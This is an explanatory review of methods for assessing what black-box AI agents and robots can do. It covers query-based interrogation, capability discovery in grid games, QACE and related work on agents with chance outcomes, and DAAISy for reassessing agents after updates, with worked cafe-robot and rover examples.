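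Sometimes an assessor cannot change one fact without changing another. For example, taking the can out of the robot's gripper makes "the robot is holding the can" false and "the arm is empty" true. Verma and Srivastava call this a soft intervention. They also allow for hard interventions, which change one fact and leave all others untouched.

They conclude that the learned description is causally sound and complete, meaning that it implies all the causal relationships in the agent's true description and no others. The proof assumes that the learned and true descriptions have identical entries in every blank, but *Asking the Right Questions* proves only that they predict the same behaviour. In the cafe with one can, an assessor could learn the precondition "the robot is not holding the can" when the robot's software actually checks whether the arm is empty. The causal conclusion therefore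 seems secure only where the assessor can vary each fact separately. It is still a much better basis for the user's reading than a log, in which nobody varied anything on purpose.

In the queries described so far, the agent only runs a plan and shows how far it got. In the same paper, Verma and Srivastava also consider queries that ask the agent which preconditions were missing when a command failed. Two of these per command would be enough, one in a state where the command fails and one where it succeeds. Freecell would then take 20 queries instead of 535. However, an agent with no record of its commands' preconditions would take on the assessor's work, because it would have to attempt the command in every possible state before it could answer.

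Verma and Srivastava's 2024 technical report, *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*, restates the method and defines what the simpler kind of query requires of the agent. The agent must be able to carry out every step it reports as completed, and it may stop only at a command whose preconditions do not hold. If it stopped early for another reason, such as a time limit, the assessor could record a precondition that does not exist.

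### Discovering capabilities without a command list

Many agents have no commands at the level their users care about. In the Zelda-like game, the agent acts through five keystrokes, and the one that defeats Ganon in one place picks up the door key in another. In the video game paper, published in 2022, Verma and colleagues therefore have the software find the agent's capabilities first and then question the agent about them.

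The software gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a state to reach, and records the resulting sequences of states, called execution traces. Suppose one trace contains three states, all with Link in cell 6. In the first, he has his back to Ganon, who is in cell 5. In the second, he faces Ganon. In the third, Ganon is gone.

The user vocabulary doesn't include the direction Link faces, so the first two states become identical in translation and the software merges them, leaving one change. Before this change, Ganon is alive, in cell 5 and next to Link. Afterwards, none of this is true and cell 5 is clear. The software records the change as a candidate capability and takes the differences between the two states as its effects. It also notes that the capability cannot require a fact to be false if it was true before the change, or true if it was false.

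So far the candidate concerns only Ganon and cells 5 and 6. To generalise it, the software puts the facts in a fixed order, numbers the objects as they appear, and replaces each object with its number. Ganon becomes 1, Link 2, cell 6 becomes 3 and cell 5 becomes 4. Because Ganon is 1 in every fact, the general description still says that the monster that dies is the one that was next to the player. A fight in cells 8 and 9 in another trace yields the same pattern, and the software combines the two candidates.

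These descriptions are incomplete because a single run shows only what changed during that run. If a capability always makes some fact true, but the fact was already true, the trace doesn't show the effect. The software fills the gaps with the interrogation algorithm, which again sets up three candidates for each gap and looks for a query that distinguishes them.

The resulting queries are plans such as "go to Ganon, then defeat Ganon". The agent has no such commands, and the software could not translate them into keystrokes because the right keys depend on where Link stands. Instead, the software works out which state should follow each step of the plan and uses these states as waypoints. It adds the details that the user vocabulary omits, then gives the agent one pair of neighbouring waypoints at a time. The agent tries to get from the first to the second by its own methods, and the software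 records only whether it gets there.

For example, the software may be testing whether the monster Ganon must be alive or dead before Link can defeat it. It places Link next to a living Ganon and asks the agent to reach the same scene without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which would be impossible if Ganon had to be dead, so the software discards that possibility.

### What the theorems guarantee

When the software adds the missing details to a waypoint, it must choose a direction for Link to face. If Link could reach the right cell but could not turn that way, the agent would fail the test for a reason unrelated to the capability. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming local connectivity, meaning that Link can always turn the required way. They also assume a deterministic, stationary and fully observable setting. Under these assumptions, Verma and colleagues prove four things about the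 result.

The description is consistent with the traces, meaning that it accounts for every recorded change. It is also *maximally* consistent, meaning that any added precondition or effect would conflict with something that an agent with the same traces might do. That agent need not be the one under assessment, so the theorem shows only that the evidence does not support adding a condition, and some omitted conditions may still be true of the assessed agent.

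The learned capabilities are also realizable, which means that some sequence of keystrokes achieves each capability wherever its preconditions hold. The proof needs both local connectivity and an adequate vocabulary. When the agent used a capability in a trace, it started from one particular detailed state. Local connectivity means it can reach that state from any other state that has the same description, and then repeat what it did. The proof relies on the vocabulary for objects and places that never occurred in a trace. If the predicates capture everything that matters, a monster in cell 9 can differ from one in cell 5 only in ways that the description already covers.

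Local connectivity can fail when a robot runs on a battery. Suppose the vocabulary has the predicate "has charge" but nothing about the level of charge, and only staff can recharge the robot. The robot can run its battery down from 90 per cent to 10, but it cannot raise the level again by itself. If carrying a tray upstairs takes 40 per cent of the battery, the robot can do it from only some of the states in which it "has charge". An assessor who always tests with a full battery will list this capability, but the robot will fail when its charge is below 40 per cent.

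The last theorem states that if every capability has some chance of appearing in a random trace, the probability of discovering all of them approaches 1 as the number of traces grows without limit. The theorem gives no rate, and finding rare capabilities can take many traces. If a capability appears in one trace in a thousand, the software has a 37 per cent chance of missing it after a thousand independent traces and a 5 per cent chance after three thousand. A list of discovered capabilities therefore shows things the agent can do but does not rule out others. This is a limitation for someone worried about what a household robot might do unexpectedly.

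### Experiments with four games

Verma and colleagues tested capability discovery on four simple grid games, the Zelda-like game and three others. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines pasta with boiling water and tuna with sauce, then mixes the two. Some ingredients may be behind a locked door. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to a piece of cheese. In Snowman, the player carries the three parts of a snowman to a goal cell, one at a time and in the right order. The vocabularies of these three games also leave out which way the player is facing.

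For each game and grid size, the researchers generated a random layout and a goal that a user might care about, then took a trace from the agent's solution. The theorem on complete discovery assumes far more traces than this. The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Search agents use A*, a standard search method, to look for a route to each waypoint. Policy agents follow a fixed rule that the researchers wrote by hand. The method also allows for agents that have learned their behaviour, but the experiments did not include any.

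In all four games, both kinds of agent needed more queries as the number of cells increased. Verma and colleagues call this expected and point out that passive learners also need more data on larger problems. The increase is still notable because a description with placeholders, such as "defeat the monster", does not get longer when the grid gets larger.

Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case. A search agent looks for a way to reach any state it is given, but a policy agent only follows its rule, and many waypoints were not on the path that rule produced. Each failed attempt used up a query, and the software then had to try another. However, each query took less time with a policy agent, because the search agent explored the possible states exhaustively.

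What a failure means also depends on what someone wants to learn from the assessment. Suppose a policy agent always fetches the key before it fights Ganon. If the assessment software places it next to Ganon without the key and sets the goal as the same scene with Ganon defeated, the agent may walk off towards the key and fail, even though its keyboard controls would have allowed it to succeed. That result is correct for a user who wants to know what this agent will accomplish when she gives it the task, but not for a safety inspector who wants to know what the machine could do under different software.

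The game experiments measure the number of queries and the time each one takes. Verma and colleagues rely on their theorems for the accuracy of the descriptions, and they ran a separate user study to test whether the descriptions help people.

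## Assessing an agent whose outcomes vary by chance

The agent interrogation algorithm discards a candidate description as soon as one test contradicts it, which is safe only if the same test always gives the same result. Suppose an assessor uses it on the cafe robot, which succeeds in picking up an object seven times in ten. The assessor tells the robot to pick up a can when it has charge, its arm is empty, and it is beside the can. Three times in ten, the robot fails and the algorithm discards the correct description. If the assessment needs ten such tests, the chance that the algorithm keeps the correct description is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent.

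A single failed pick in the dark proves almost nothing, but a single success proves that the robot does not need light to pick up a can. The success does not show that the robot is reliable in the dark, since even a robot that succeeds there only one time in ten could pass a single test.

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, Verma and colleagues presented Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), a method for assessing agents whose outcomes vary by chance. QACE keeps the form with blanks and the three candidates for each blank, but changes the tests and how the software uses their results.

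### Tests that run several times

A QACE query consists of a starting state, a policy, a goal, a limit on the number of steps and a number of attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is at a table with a soda can, a plate and a bowl. Under the policy, the robot picks up an item if its arm is empty, goes to the dishwasher if it is holding something, and puts the item in once it gets there. If a pick has no effect, the robot tries again, whereas a fixed plan would send it to the dishwasher without an item.

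In the experiments, the agent carried out each policy five times. It responded with a record of every transition and whether it had reached the goal in at least one attempt. One success was enough because it proves that reaching the goal is possible.

Probabilities also make the set of candidate descriptions infinite, since a description with a probability of 0.7 differs from one with 0.71. QACE therefore first learns a description that only lists what may happen, such as "the robot holds the item, or it loses its charge", then estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. Planning researchers call the description without probabilities a fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) model.

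### How the software builds a test

QACE again combines two candidates into a joint model with two copies of every fact, and searches for a situation in which the copies differ. It applies the same chance outcome to both copies at every step, so they stay identical until the policy reaches the one blank that the candidates fill in differently. If the outcomes were chosen separately, a pick could succeed in one copy and fail in the other, and the copies would differ even though both candidates describe picking the same way.

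A planner that handles non-deterministic problems does the search. Such planners classify policies by how surely they reach the goal. A weak policy may reach it, a strong cyclic policy reaches it if every possible outcome eventually occurs, and a strong policy reaches it whatever the outcomes. Verma and colleagues state that a strong policy always exists when two candidates differ in a single blank, and that the policy's last command is always the one being examined.

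Their proof is a sketch that covers only this last command, and the guarantee seems to depend on where the test starts. Suppose the software is examining the command to place an item and has already established that the robot must be holding one. If the test starts with an empty arm, the robot has to pick something up first. No policy can guarantee that, because the robot may lose its charge while trying. The software needs a starting state in which the robot already holds an item.

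As with the interrogation algorithm, a condition that the software has not yet examined can stop the robot partway through a test. The test is then inconclusive, and the software has to start from another state. To avoid long searches, it keeps a pool of states in which commands are known to work. Once it has learned a command's preconditions and at least one of its effects, it uses that command only where the preconditions hold, to reach new states. In the worst case the search for a usable state grows exponentially, but in the experiments this exploration always found at least one command that the agent could carry out.

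### Reading the results

To test a possible precondition, the software again changes one fact in a state where the command has worked. If the robot picks up the can even once while uncharged, charge is not a precondition. If it rejects the command every time, the software records charge as a precondition. This works because, in descriptions of this kind, the state alone determines whether the robot can attempt a command, and only the outcome is left to chance.

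A refused command can look the same as an attempt that changed nothing. If the agent does not report refusals, an assessor who sees only the states before and after has to repeat the command to tell them apart. A permitted pick changes nothing one time in ten. The probability that five permitted picks all change nothing is therefore 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so the assessor will very rarely mistake them for refusals. For a capability that changes nothing in eight attempts out of ten, the probability is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, so five attempts would often lead the assessor to record a precondition that does not exist.

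To find effects, the software again compares the states before and after each attempt and records every new combination of changes as a possible outcome. When all the blanks are full, it estimates each outcome's probability by dividing the number of times that outcome occurred by the number of times the agent used the capability. If 50 picks gave 35 held items, 10 lost charges and 5 attempts with no change, the estimates are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

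### Identifiable effects

Counting works only if the assessor can tell which outcome occurred. This is easy for pick-item, because a held can, a flat battery and an unchanged scene look different. Verma and colleagues give an abstract example in which whether the assessor can tell depends on the starting state. The capability in their example requires p1 and p2 to be true and p3 to be false, and it has three possible outcomes.

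| Outcome | Probability | Afterwards, if p4 was true before | Afterwards, if p4 was false before |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3 and p4 become true | 0.2 | p2, p3 and p4 true | p2, p3 and p4 true |
| p3 becomes true, p2 becomes false | 0.5 | p3 and p4 true, p2 false | p3 true, p2 and p4 false |
| p3 becomes true, p2 and p4 become false | 0.3 | p3 true, p2 and p4 false | p3 true, p2 and p4 false |

If p4 is true at the start, the three outcomes lead to different results, and an assessor can count each one separately. If p4 is false at the start, the last two outcomes lead to the same result, so the assessor sees only two results, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Verma and colleagues call a capability's effects identifiable if, from at least one state, every outcome leads to a different result.

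They prove that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of attempts per query grows without limit, if the effects are identifiable and the description is already sound and complete. The proof covers only estimates based on attempts that start from a state where the outcomes are distinguishable. An assessor who includes other attempts may assign some outcomes to the wrong row, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

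Identifiability is sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, a clumsy robot might bump into a light switch and leave the light on, leave it off, or not move the switch. If the light starts on, leaving it on looks the same as not moving the switch, and if it starts off, leaving it off does, so no single starting state separates all three outcomes. But the assessor can measure how often the light goes off when it starts on and how often it comes on when it starts off, then subtract both probabilities from 1 to get the probability that the switch doesn't move.

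### How many attempts are enough

Since every predicate gives a capability two blanks to fill, Verma and colleagues calculate that each capability appears in at least 2 × |P| queries, where |P| is the number of predicates. With five attempts per query and the cafe's five predicates, each capability gets at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 attempts. Some of these happen in states where the robot refuses the command, so they provide no evidence about outcomes. But other queries may use the same command along the way, which adds to the total. Fifty usable attempts is therefore a reasonable working estimate for the cafe.

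If an outcome has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n.

| True probability of the outcome | Chance of missing it in 5 attempts | Chance of missing it in 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.00001 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 2,995 |

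The outcome in which pick-item changes nothing probably won't appear in a single query, but it will almost certainly appear at least once across all the queries. An outcome with probability 0.01, such as the robot dropping a bowl of hot soup, more likely than not won't appear at all during the assessment.

These figures affect the theorem about soundness and completeness, which applies to the description before the software estimates probabilities, and so after a limited number of attempts. The proof of completeness relies on every effect "eventually" appearing, which only an unlimited number of attempts could ensure. The description is still sound, because it includes only outcomes that the assessor saw. But it is complete only with a certain probability, which is low for rare outcomes. Staff who receive a "complete" description based on 50 attempts can be fairly confident that it includes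 any outcome that happens at least one time in twenty, but they can't conclude from it that the robot never drops soup.

The probabilities are uncertain too. For an estimate p from n attempts, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the margin is 0.13, so the true probability could well be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. The assessor would need 323 usable attempts to reduce the margin to 0.05, which may take minutes in a simulator but could take days on a real robot.

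### What a user can calculate from the description

Suppose the staff want the robot to clear three plates, and that moving and placing always work. If the robot gets one attempt per plate and the attempts are independent, it will clear all three with probability 0.7³, or 34 per cent. Few people would guess this figure, which is more useful than the 70 per cent in the description.

Retrying after "no change" helps, because the robot still has its charge. With retries, it picks up a given plate with probability 0.7/0.9, the 78 per cent implied by the pick-item description, and all three plates with probability 0.47. If someone recharges the robot whenever its battery goes flat, it will eventually clear every plate. On average it loses its charge 0.2/0.7 times for each plate it picks up, so the staff can expect a little under one recharge for every three plates.

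A measurement that seems precise enough for one pick is of little use for predicting a longer job, because the margin of error grows with the number of picks. If the true probability of a successful pick is 0.57, three single attempts all succeed 19 per cent of the time. If it is 0.83, they all succeed 57 per cent of the time.

Multiplication also assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance that a retry will succeed when a heavy item caused the failure. Estimates can also be too low. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examines a method that estimates an agent's overall success rate by splitting a task into subtasks. Its estimates varied less than those from repeating the whole task, but they underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks because the method's assumptions were too restrictive. For example, an agent may finish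 a task by a route that skips an expected step. For a job that matters, the staff would do better to also test the whole job a few dozen times.

### Experiments with five simulated agents

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five agents, all in simulation.

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe server robot | 5 | 4 | A Fetch robot with its own task and motion planner |
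| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | A 2004 competition problem in which handling a box can destroy it |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | A 2004 competition problem with flat tyres |
| First responder robot | 13 | 10 | A 2008 competition problem with fires and injured people |
| Elevator control agent | 12 | 10 | A 2006 competition problem with several lifts |

The software learned from one small problem per agent, with at most seven objects. To see whether the placeholders made the descriptions general, the researchers then checked them on problems with twice as many objects.

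Verma and colleagues compared their method with GLIB, a program that Rohan Chitnis and colleagues published in 2021. GLIB makes up goals far from the starting state, has the agent try to reach them, and learns from whatever happens. It does not look for situations in which two candidate descriptions disagree. The GLIB-G version sets goals about particular objects, such as a certain box on a certain shelf, while the GLIB-L version sets goals in general terms. Chitnis and colleagues designed GLIB for an agent that explores on its own, so Verma and colleagues had to adapt it for an outside assessor. They kept its published settings for two of the agents and tuned it extensively for the others. They could not run it on the cafe robot because the robot's planner was incompatible with it.

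Each method ran 30 times on each of the other four agents, with a limit of four hours. QACE needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that GLIB-G took to reach its best accuracy, and finished sooner on three of the four agents. GLIB-G often got stuck once it had learned something false, because it kept producing the same plan from the same faulty description. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals that it hardly acted on the more complex agents before time ran out.

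GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues say this is because the robot has only two capabilities, one of them deterministic, so a few observations are enough to learn them. But their own list gives the warehouse robot four capabilities. The agent with two is the driving agent, which always succeeds at changing a tyre. Either the explanation or the list must be wrong, so it is unclear why the warehouse robot was an exception. It is still plausible that carefully chosen queries help less on simple agents.

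The exact variational distance for QACE's descriptions was close to zero for all five agents. Fifty attempts at pick-item would typically leave an error of about 0.05. Either the researchers count that as close to zero, or their software collected considerably more attempts than the minimum.

The bigger limitation is that, for four of the five agents, a correct description in the right form already existed, as it did for the interrogation algorithm's test problems. These four came from planning competitions, whose organisers had written the agents' true behaviour in PPDDL or a closely related language, although Verma and colleagues added the probabilities for the first responder robot themselves. The cafe robot is a more realistic test because its planner turns each command into motor movements that depend on how the objects are arranged, and its internal vocabulary is larger than the five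 predicates the software used. QACE's description of this robot was also accurate, but this is a single robot in a single simulated room.

### Finding capabilities that have no names

QACE needs a list of commands, while the method for discovering capabilities in video games does not but assumes that outcomes are certain. Combining the two is difficult because a single capability with different possible outcomes can look like several capabilities in a set of execution traces. Suppose the monster Ganon dies in 70 per cent of Link's attacks, while in 20 per cent Link dies and the game ends. In the traces, attacking Ganon would look like two separate capabilities, one for killing Ganon and one for getting killed.

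*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2023) proposed a solution. Its software finds candidate capabilities and completes their descriptions much as the video-game method does, then merges candidates that are different outcomes of the same capability. The test problems included the Zelda-like game and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

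Bramblett and colleagues went further in December 2025. They define a capability by its intent, a condition that the agent tries to bring about, such as "room 1 is clean". Their software lets the simulator run at random, notes which facts change, and treats each change as something the agent might be able to achieve on purpose. It then asks the agent to do so from various states and records where it ends up. Their descriptions can also contain "or", which QACE's cannot. In their example, a robot that has a vacuum cleaner, and that is either charged or at its charger, gets one of three results when it tries to clean a room:

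- The room is clean and the robot has no charge (probability 0.5).
- The room is clean and the robot is at its charger (0.25).
- The room is still dirty and the robot has no charge (0.25).

A user can work out that the room gets clean three times in four, and that the robot ends up without charge equally often.

The software chooses its tests by comparing two descriptions that both fit all its observations. In the pessimistic one, a capability has its observed effects only in the exact states where the software has tried it. The optimistic one extends those effects to every state in which nothing different has happened. The software lacks information wherever the two differ, so it searches for a policy that leads to the largest difference and has the agent carry it out 25 times. It stops after 20 queries in a row that reveal nothing new, or when time runs out, and returns the pessimistic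 description.

Bramblett and colleagues prove that when the two descriptions agree, they match the agent's true behaviour, provided that the assessor has already seen every possible effect of every capability in every state. However, the descriptions will agree everywhere if the assessor has tried a capability once in every state, even though it may have missed many outcomes. Agreement therefore shows that every state has been tested, but not that every outcome has been seen. The method prioritises new transitions over repeating known ones, so it makes no extra effort to find rare failures in familiar states. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has about a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in 25 attempts.

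The test agents were more varied than QACE's. They included an agent trained to play the cooking game Overcooked, a robot arm called SayCan that moves blocks in simulation, and an agent that navigates a small grid of keys, doors and lava. The last two use small language models from 2024 and 2025 to choose their actions, so their success rates don't show how well current systems would perform.

The descriptions showed odd behaviour. The grid agent reached the north-west corner in only 10 per cent of attempts, and tended to pick up a key and open a door that it did not need. It fetched the blue key in 80 per cent of attempts when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started close to the key. SayCan put the green block on the yellow one in about 6 per cent of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40 per cent. When the two blocks were close together, its vision system often mistook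 the yellow block for the green one. A user could not have guessed any of this from a command such as "put the green block on the yellow block".

Most of these agents have no known true description, so Bramblett and colleagues compared each learned description with a fresh sample of a thousand runs. Compared with a version of the software that chose its tests at random, the full method's error was about 60 per cent lower on the grid and in Overcooked, but only about 20 per cent lower on SayCan, whose behaviour was so erratic that planned tests often missed the situations they were meant to reach. In one blocks world, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. Before the comparison, the researchers removed every rule under which the agent never achieves its intent. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well the method predicts where an agent is bound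 to fail, which users would also want to know.

The method has a wider scope but does not produce general descriptions. An earlier version used placeholders, as QACE does, and its predictions were poor because the grid agent could fetch the key from some areas but not from others that were connected in the same way. The published version describes each capability for particular objects and, in its pessimistic form, for particular states. The small cafe, with three locations and two items, has 90 possible states, counting where the robot and the items are and whether the robot has charge. Testing one capability 25 times in each state would take up to 2,250 attempts, and the result would not apply to a new table. QACE needs far fewer attempts because it assumes that one short rule covers every table and item, which is false for an agent as irregular as the grid agent.

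The software also cannot yet distinguish an agent's preferences from its abilities. One agent in the experiments always placed block A on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B. It could have placed A on B even when C was clear, but its planner broke ties in favour of C. Bramblett and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Work from other groups

QACE and the two methods for finding unnamed capabilities under chance all come from the Arizona State laboratory and its collaborators. Related work elsewhere mostly answers different questions. *ROVER* (2025) checks black-box policies for mobile robots against requirements written in advance in a formal language for describing behavior over time. It measures how robustly each run meets them. This suits a regulator who already knows what to demand, such as a minimum distance from people, but it does not produce a list of what the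 robot can do. *ROVER* also describes a more common approach, which estimates the probability of failure by running the robot many times in simulation. The table of missed outcomes applies to that approach as well as to QACE.

A theorem about agents that are almost optimal across a wide range of goals showed that an assessor can approximately reconstruct what such an agent knows about its environment by questioning it only as a black box. The original proof assumed a deterministic agent and a fully observable environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires less generality of the agent, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting at random. The reconstruction describes the agent's environment, but a user wants to know what the agent will achieve in it. The theorem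 also still requires a competent agent, so it does not cover a robot that stacks the green block correctly one time in sixteen.

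## Reassessing an agent whose abilities have changed

A capability description records what an agent could do when someone assessed it. If an update, further learning or a broken part later changes the agent, the description stays the same, and readers can't tell from it that the agent has changed.

If the agent has lost an ability, the old description is unsound. It lists results the agent can no longer achieve, so users give orders that fail. The description is incomplete if the agent has gained an ability. Often this means only that users miss a chance to use the new ability, but it can also hide a danger, such as a household robot that can now open the medicine cupboard.

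One update can change several things about an agent at once. Nayyar and colleagues describe a rover that used to need half a charge to collect a rock sample, which left it on reserve power. After an update, it needs a full battery and ends up with half a charge. Mission planners who rely on the old description will wrongly expect the rover to be on reserve power after each sample.

### Counting the changes

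Nayyar and colleagues measure drift by comparing the old and new descriptions entry by entry. An entry is one blank in the form. If γ is an entry and μ(γ) is the value that a description gives it, then

Δ(M_old, M_new) = |{γ : μ_old(γ) ≠ μ_new(γ)}|,

which is the number of entries whose values differ. Their table of the rover's "sample-rock" command gives the following differences.

| Entry for "sample-rock" | Old description | New description |
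|---|---|---|
| Precondition: battery half charged | must be true | does not matter |
| Precondition: battery full | does not matter | must be true |
| Effect on "battery half charged" | becomes false | becomes true |
| Effect on "battery full" | no change | becomes false |
| Effect on "battery on reserve" | becomes true | no change |

Everything else is the same in both versions, including the need to be at the right waypoint, so the drift is 5. The planning benchmark that inspired the rover has 402 entries, and 5 changes would be a drift of just over 1 per cent.

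Drift measures how much of the description needs correcting, not how much the change matters. Changes to five entries can ruin a sampling mission, while fifty changes to commands that nobody uses would do no harm.

### Asking only about what may have changed

If only 1 per cent of the description of an agent's abilities is out of date, an assessor who starts from scratch uses nearly all the queries to confirm what the old description already recorded. Nayyar and colleagues' method, Differential Assessment of AI Systems (DAAISy), starts from the old description instead. It also needs a few recorded steps of the changed agent's behaviour and a simulator in which the agent can answer queries.

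The software first uses the recorded steps to look for contradictions. Each successful step rules out some of the seven possible combinations of precondition and effect for a command and a predicate.

| The fact before and after the command | Combinations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| true, then true | must be true, no change; no condition, becomes true; no condition, no change |
| true, then false | must be true, becomes false; no condition, becomes false |
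| false, then true | must be false, becomes true; no condition, becomes true |
| false, then false | must be false, no change; no condition, becomes false; no condition, no change |

If the old description's combination is no longer possible, the software marks both of its entries as suspect. For example, a record might show the updated rover taking one sample with a full battery. "Battery full" changes from true to false, but in the old description the command leaves it unchanged. "Battery half charged" changes from false to true, but in the old description it had to be true beforehand and became false. "Battery on reserve" stays false when it should have become true. The software therefore marks six entries, five of which have actually changed.

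(This treats full, half and reserve as three separate levels, which is how the effects in the table work. Read that strictly, the old rover could not have taken a sample with a full battery, which doesn't fit the story. If a full battery also counts as half charged, the sample still contradicts the old description, but the change to "battery on reserve" may escape notice.)

Some entries need no query. If the rover has carried out a command successfully once with a fact true and once with it false, that fact is not a precondition of the command. For the remaining entries, the software questions the agent, much as the agent interrogation algorithm does. If the command appears in the recorded steps, the software takes the state from just before it, makes the fact false, and has the agent carry out that single command. The software has to search for a longer plan only when the command is missing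 from the record.

Entries that the software has not marked keep their old values and are not checked. This reduces the work of reassessment, but any change the first stage misses stays in the description as an error.

### Why losses are harder to see than gains

Suppose the cafe robot used to need an empty arm to open the kitchen door, and an update lets it open the door while holding a tray. The first recorded step where it does this contradicts the old precondition, so the software marks the entry.

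If the update is reversed, the robot could once open the door while holding a tray but now needs an empty arm. Its arm has been empty every time it has opened the door since the update, but the old description allows that too because it had no condition about the arm. The record contains no failures either, because the robot's planner accounts for the new limit and never sends the robot to the closed door with a tray. A month of such records would fit the old description as well as a single day's would. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava remark in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, a conference poster on the same method, that observations of reduced applicability are "almost never available".

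The rover example is easier than the problem it is meant to illustrate. Its update changed the effects of sampling as well as the preconditions, so a single success was enough to reveal the change. A single success would not reveal an update that only adds a precondition.

The argument also assumes that the agent's planner takes the loss into account. That assumption is reasonable after a software update but less so after damage. If a worn gripper can no longer turn the door handle and the planner has no information about the wear, the robot will keep trying and failing, and staff will notice. DAAISy's observations include only steps the agent completed, so its first stage would not use those failures.

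### What an unexpectedly long plan reveals

A robot that can no longer take the direct route to a goal may still reach it by a detour. Nayyar and colleagues therefore define a loss of ability as an increase in the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The extreme case is when the second state can no longer be reached.

To find such increases, they set the agent to always use the fewest possible steps. The software takes pairs of states from the agent's recorded run and uses the old description to work out the shortest plan from one to the other. If that plan has fewer steps than the agent took, something must have become harder.

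In the cafe, the robot might be at the closed kitchen door with a tray in its gripper and a shelf beside it. Its task is to get the door open and still be holding the tray. Under the old description, it only has to open the door. The updated robot instead puts the tray on the shelf, opens the door and picks the tray up again. The software finds the first command in the old plan that differs from what the robot did, and marks every entry for that command. Here it correctly picks out "open door" as the command that changed, and querying the robot can then show that its arm must be empty to open the door.

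Nayyar and colleagues argue that the first command in the old plan that differs from the new one was "definitely affected", because it must have become impossible or lost its old effect. But the command may still work as before and no longer help the agent reach its goal, because a later command in the old plan has changed.

Suppose there is no shelf by the door, and the robot and the tray start at the counter. The old plan has three steps: pick up the tray, go to the door, open it. The updated robot needs five: go to the door, open it, come back to the counter, pick up the tray, return to the door. The plans first differ at "pick up the tray", which works as before. The software would query the robot about picking things up, find no change, and leave the false entry for "open door" in place unless another part of the record showed the error.

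The comparison can also miss a loss when the detour has a lasting effect. If the robot now needs the lamp on before it can open the door, it will switch on the lamp and then open the door. Under the old description, it also takes two steps to reach a state with the lamp on and the door open, so the lengths match and the software detects no loss.

All of this depends on the agent planning optimally, which here means using the fewest commands. If the agent accepts any plan that works, a long route may reflect a new limit or just a poor choice, and users can't tell which from the length. An agent that follows a fixed or learned rule may have no setting that makes it plan optimally. A robot built to save its battery might also prefer four easy movements to two strenuous ones.

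Needless detours by the agent would make the software use more queries, but they would not in themselves introduce errors into the description, because the software still queries the agent before changing a suspect entry. If the agent took many detours, the software would mark most commands as suspect, and the assessor might as well start from scratch.

Users can detect that an agent has gained an ability even if it doesn't plan optimally. If a robot opens the door with a tray in its gripper, it has shown that it can, however indirect the rest of its route was.

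### Queries against relearning from scratch

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six problems from the International Planning Competition. They used the benchmark itself as the changed agent and made "old" descriptions of it by randomly removing or adding entries. For each problem, they gave the software one recorded ten-step run from a planner that finds the shortest solution, and they used the same run at every level of drift.

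The table gives the average number of queries when half the entries had changed, compared with the agent interrogation algorithm at the same accuracy.

| Test problem | Entries | Queries from scratch | Queries with DAAISy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 0.24 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 0.26 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 0.29 |
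| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 0.23 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 0.19 |

DAAISy needed between a fifth and a little under half as many queries, with the largest reduction on the largest problem. The number of queries rose with drift in all six problems, because more changes lead to more suspect entries. Nayyar and colleagues describe this number as proportional to the drift, so for a small update such as the rover's, the reduction should be larger than the table suggests.

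With half of the Rovers entries changed, 201 were wrong at the start, but DAAISy asked only 61 questions. Some of the others needed no question because the recorded steps had already settled them, and one answer can sometimes settle several entries. But DAAISy also missed changes. Nayyar and colleagues say that it always finds the right value for an entry it has correctly marked as changed, so the remaining errors come from changes it didn't mark. Ten recorded steps are very few for a rover with nine commands, and if a command doesn't occur in the record, only the plan-length comparison can flag it as possibly changed.

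Accuracy, measured as the share of correct entries, was nearly perfect for Gripper and Blocksworld up to a drift of 40 per cent. It stayed at 70 per cent or more in five of the six problems when over half of the entries had changed, and at 50 per cent or more in all six even when every entry had changed. The last result is a large improvement, because the method started from a description with no correct entries, but the resulting description would still be a poor guide for users. Even at 70 per cent accuracy, six of Gripper's 20 entries are wrong, an average of two for each of its three commands, and one wrong precondition can make an order fail.

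The interrogation algorithm, by contrast, continues until every entry is right. If its earlier experiments are comparable with these, an assessor who has started afresh could go from DAAISy's accuracy to a perfect description with 2 more queries for Gripper, 8 for Blocksworld and 54 for Rovers. At the speed of the earlier experiments, completely reassessing Rovers would take under ten seconds.

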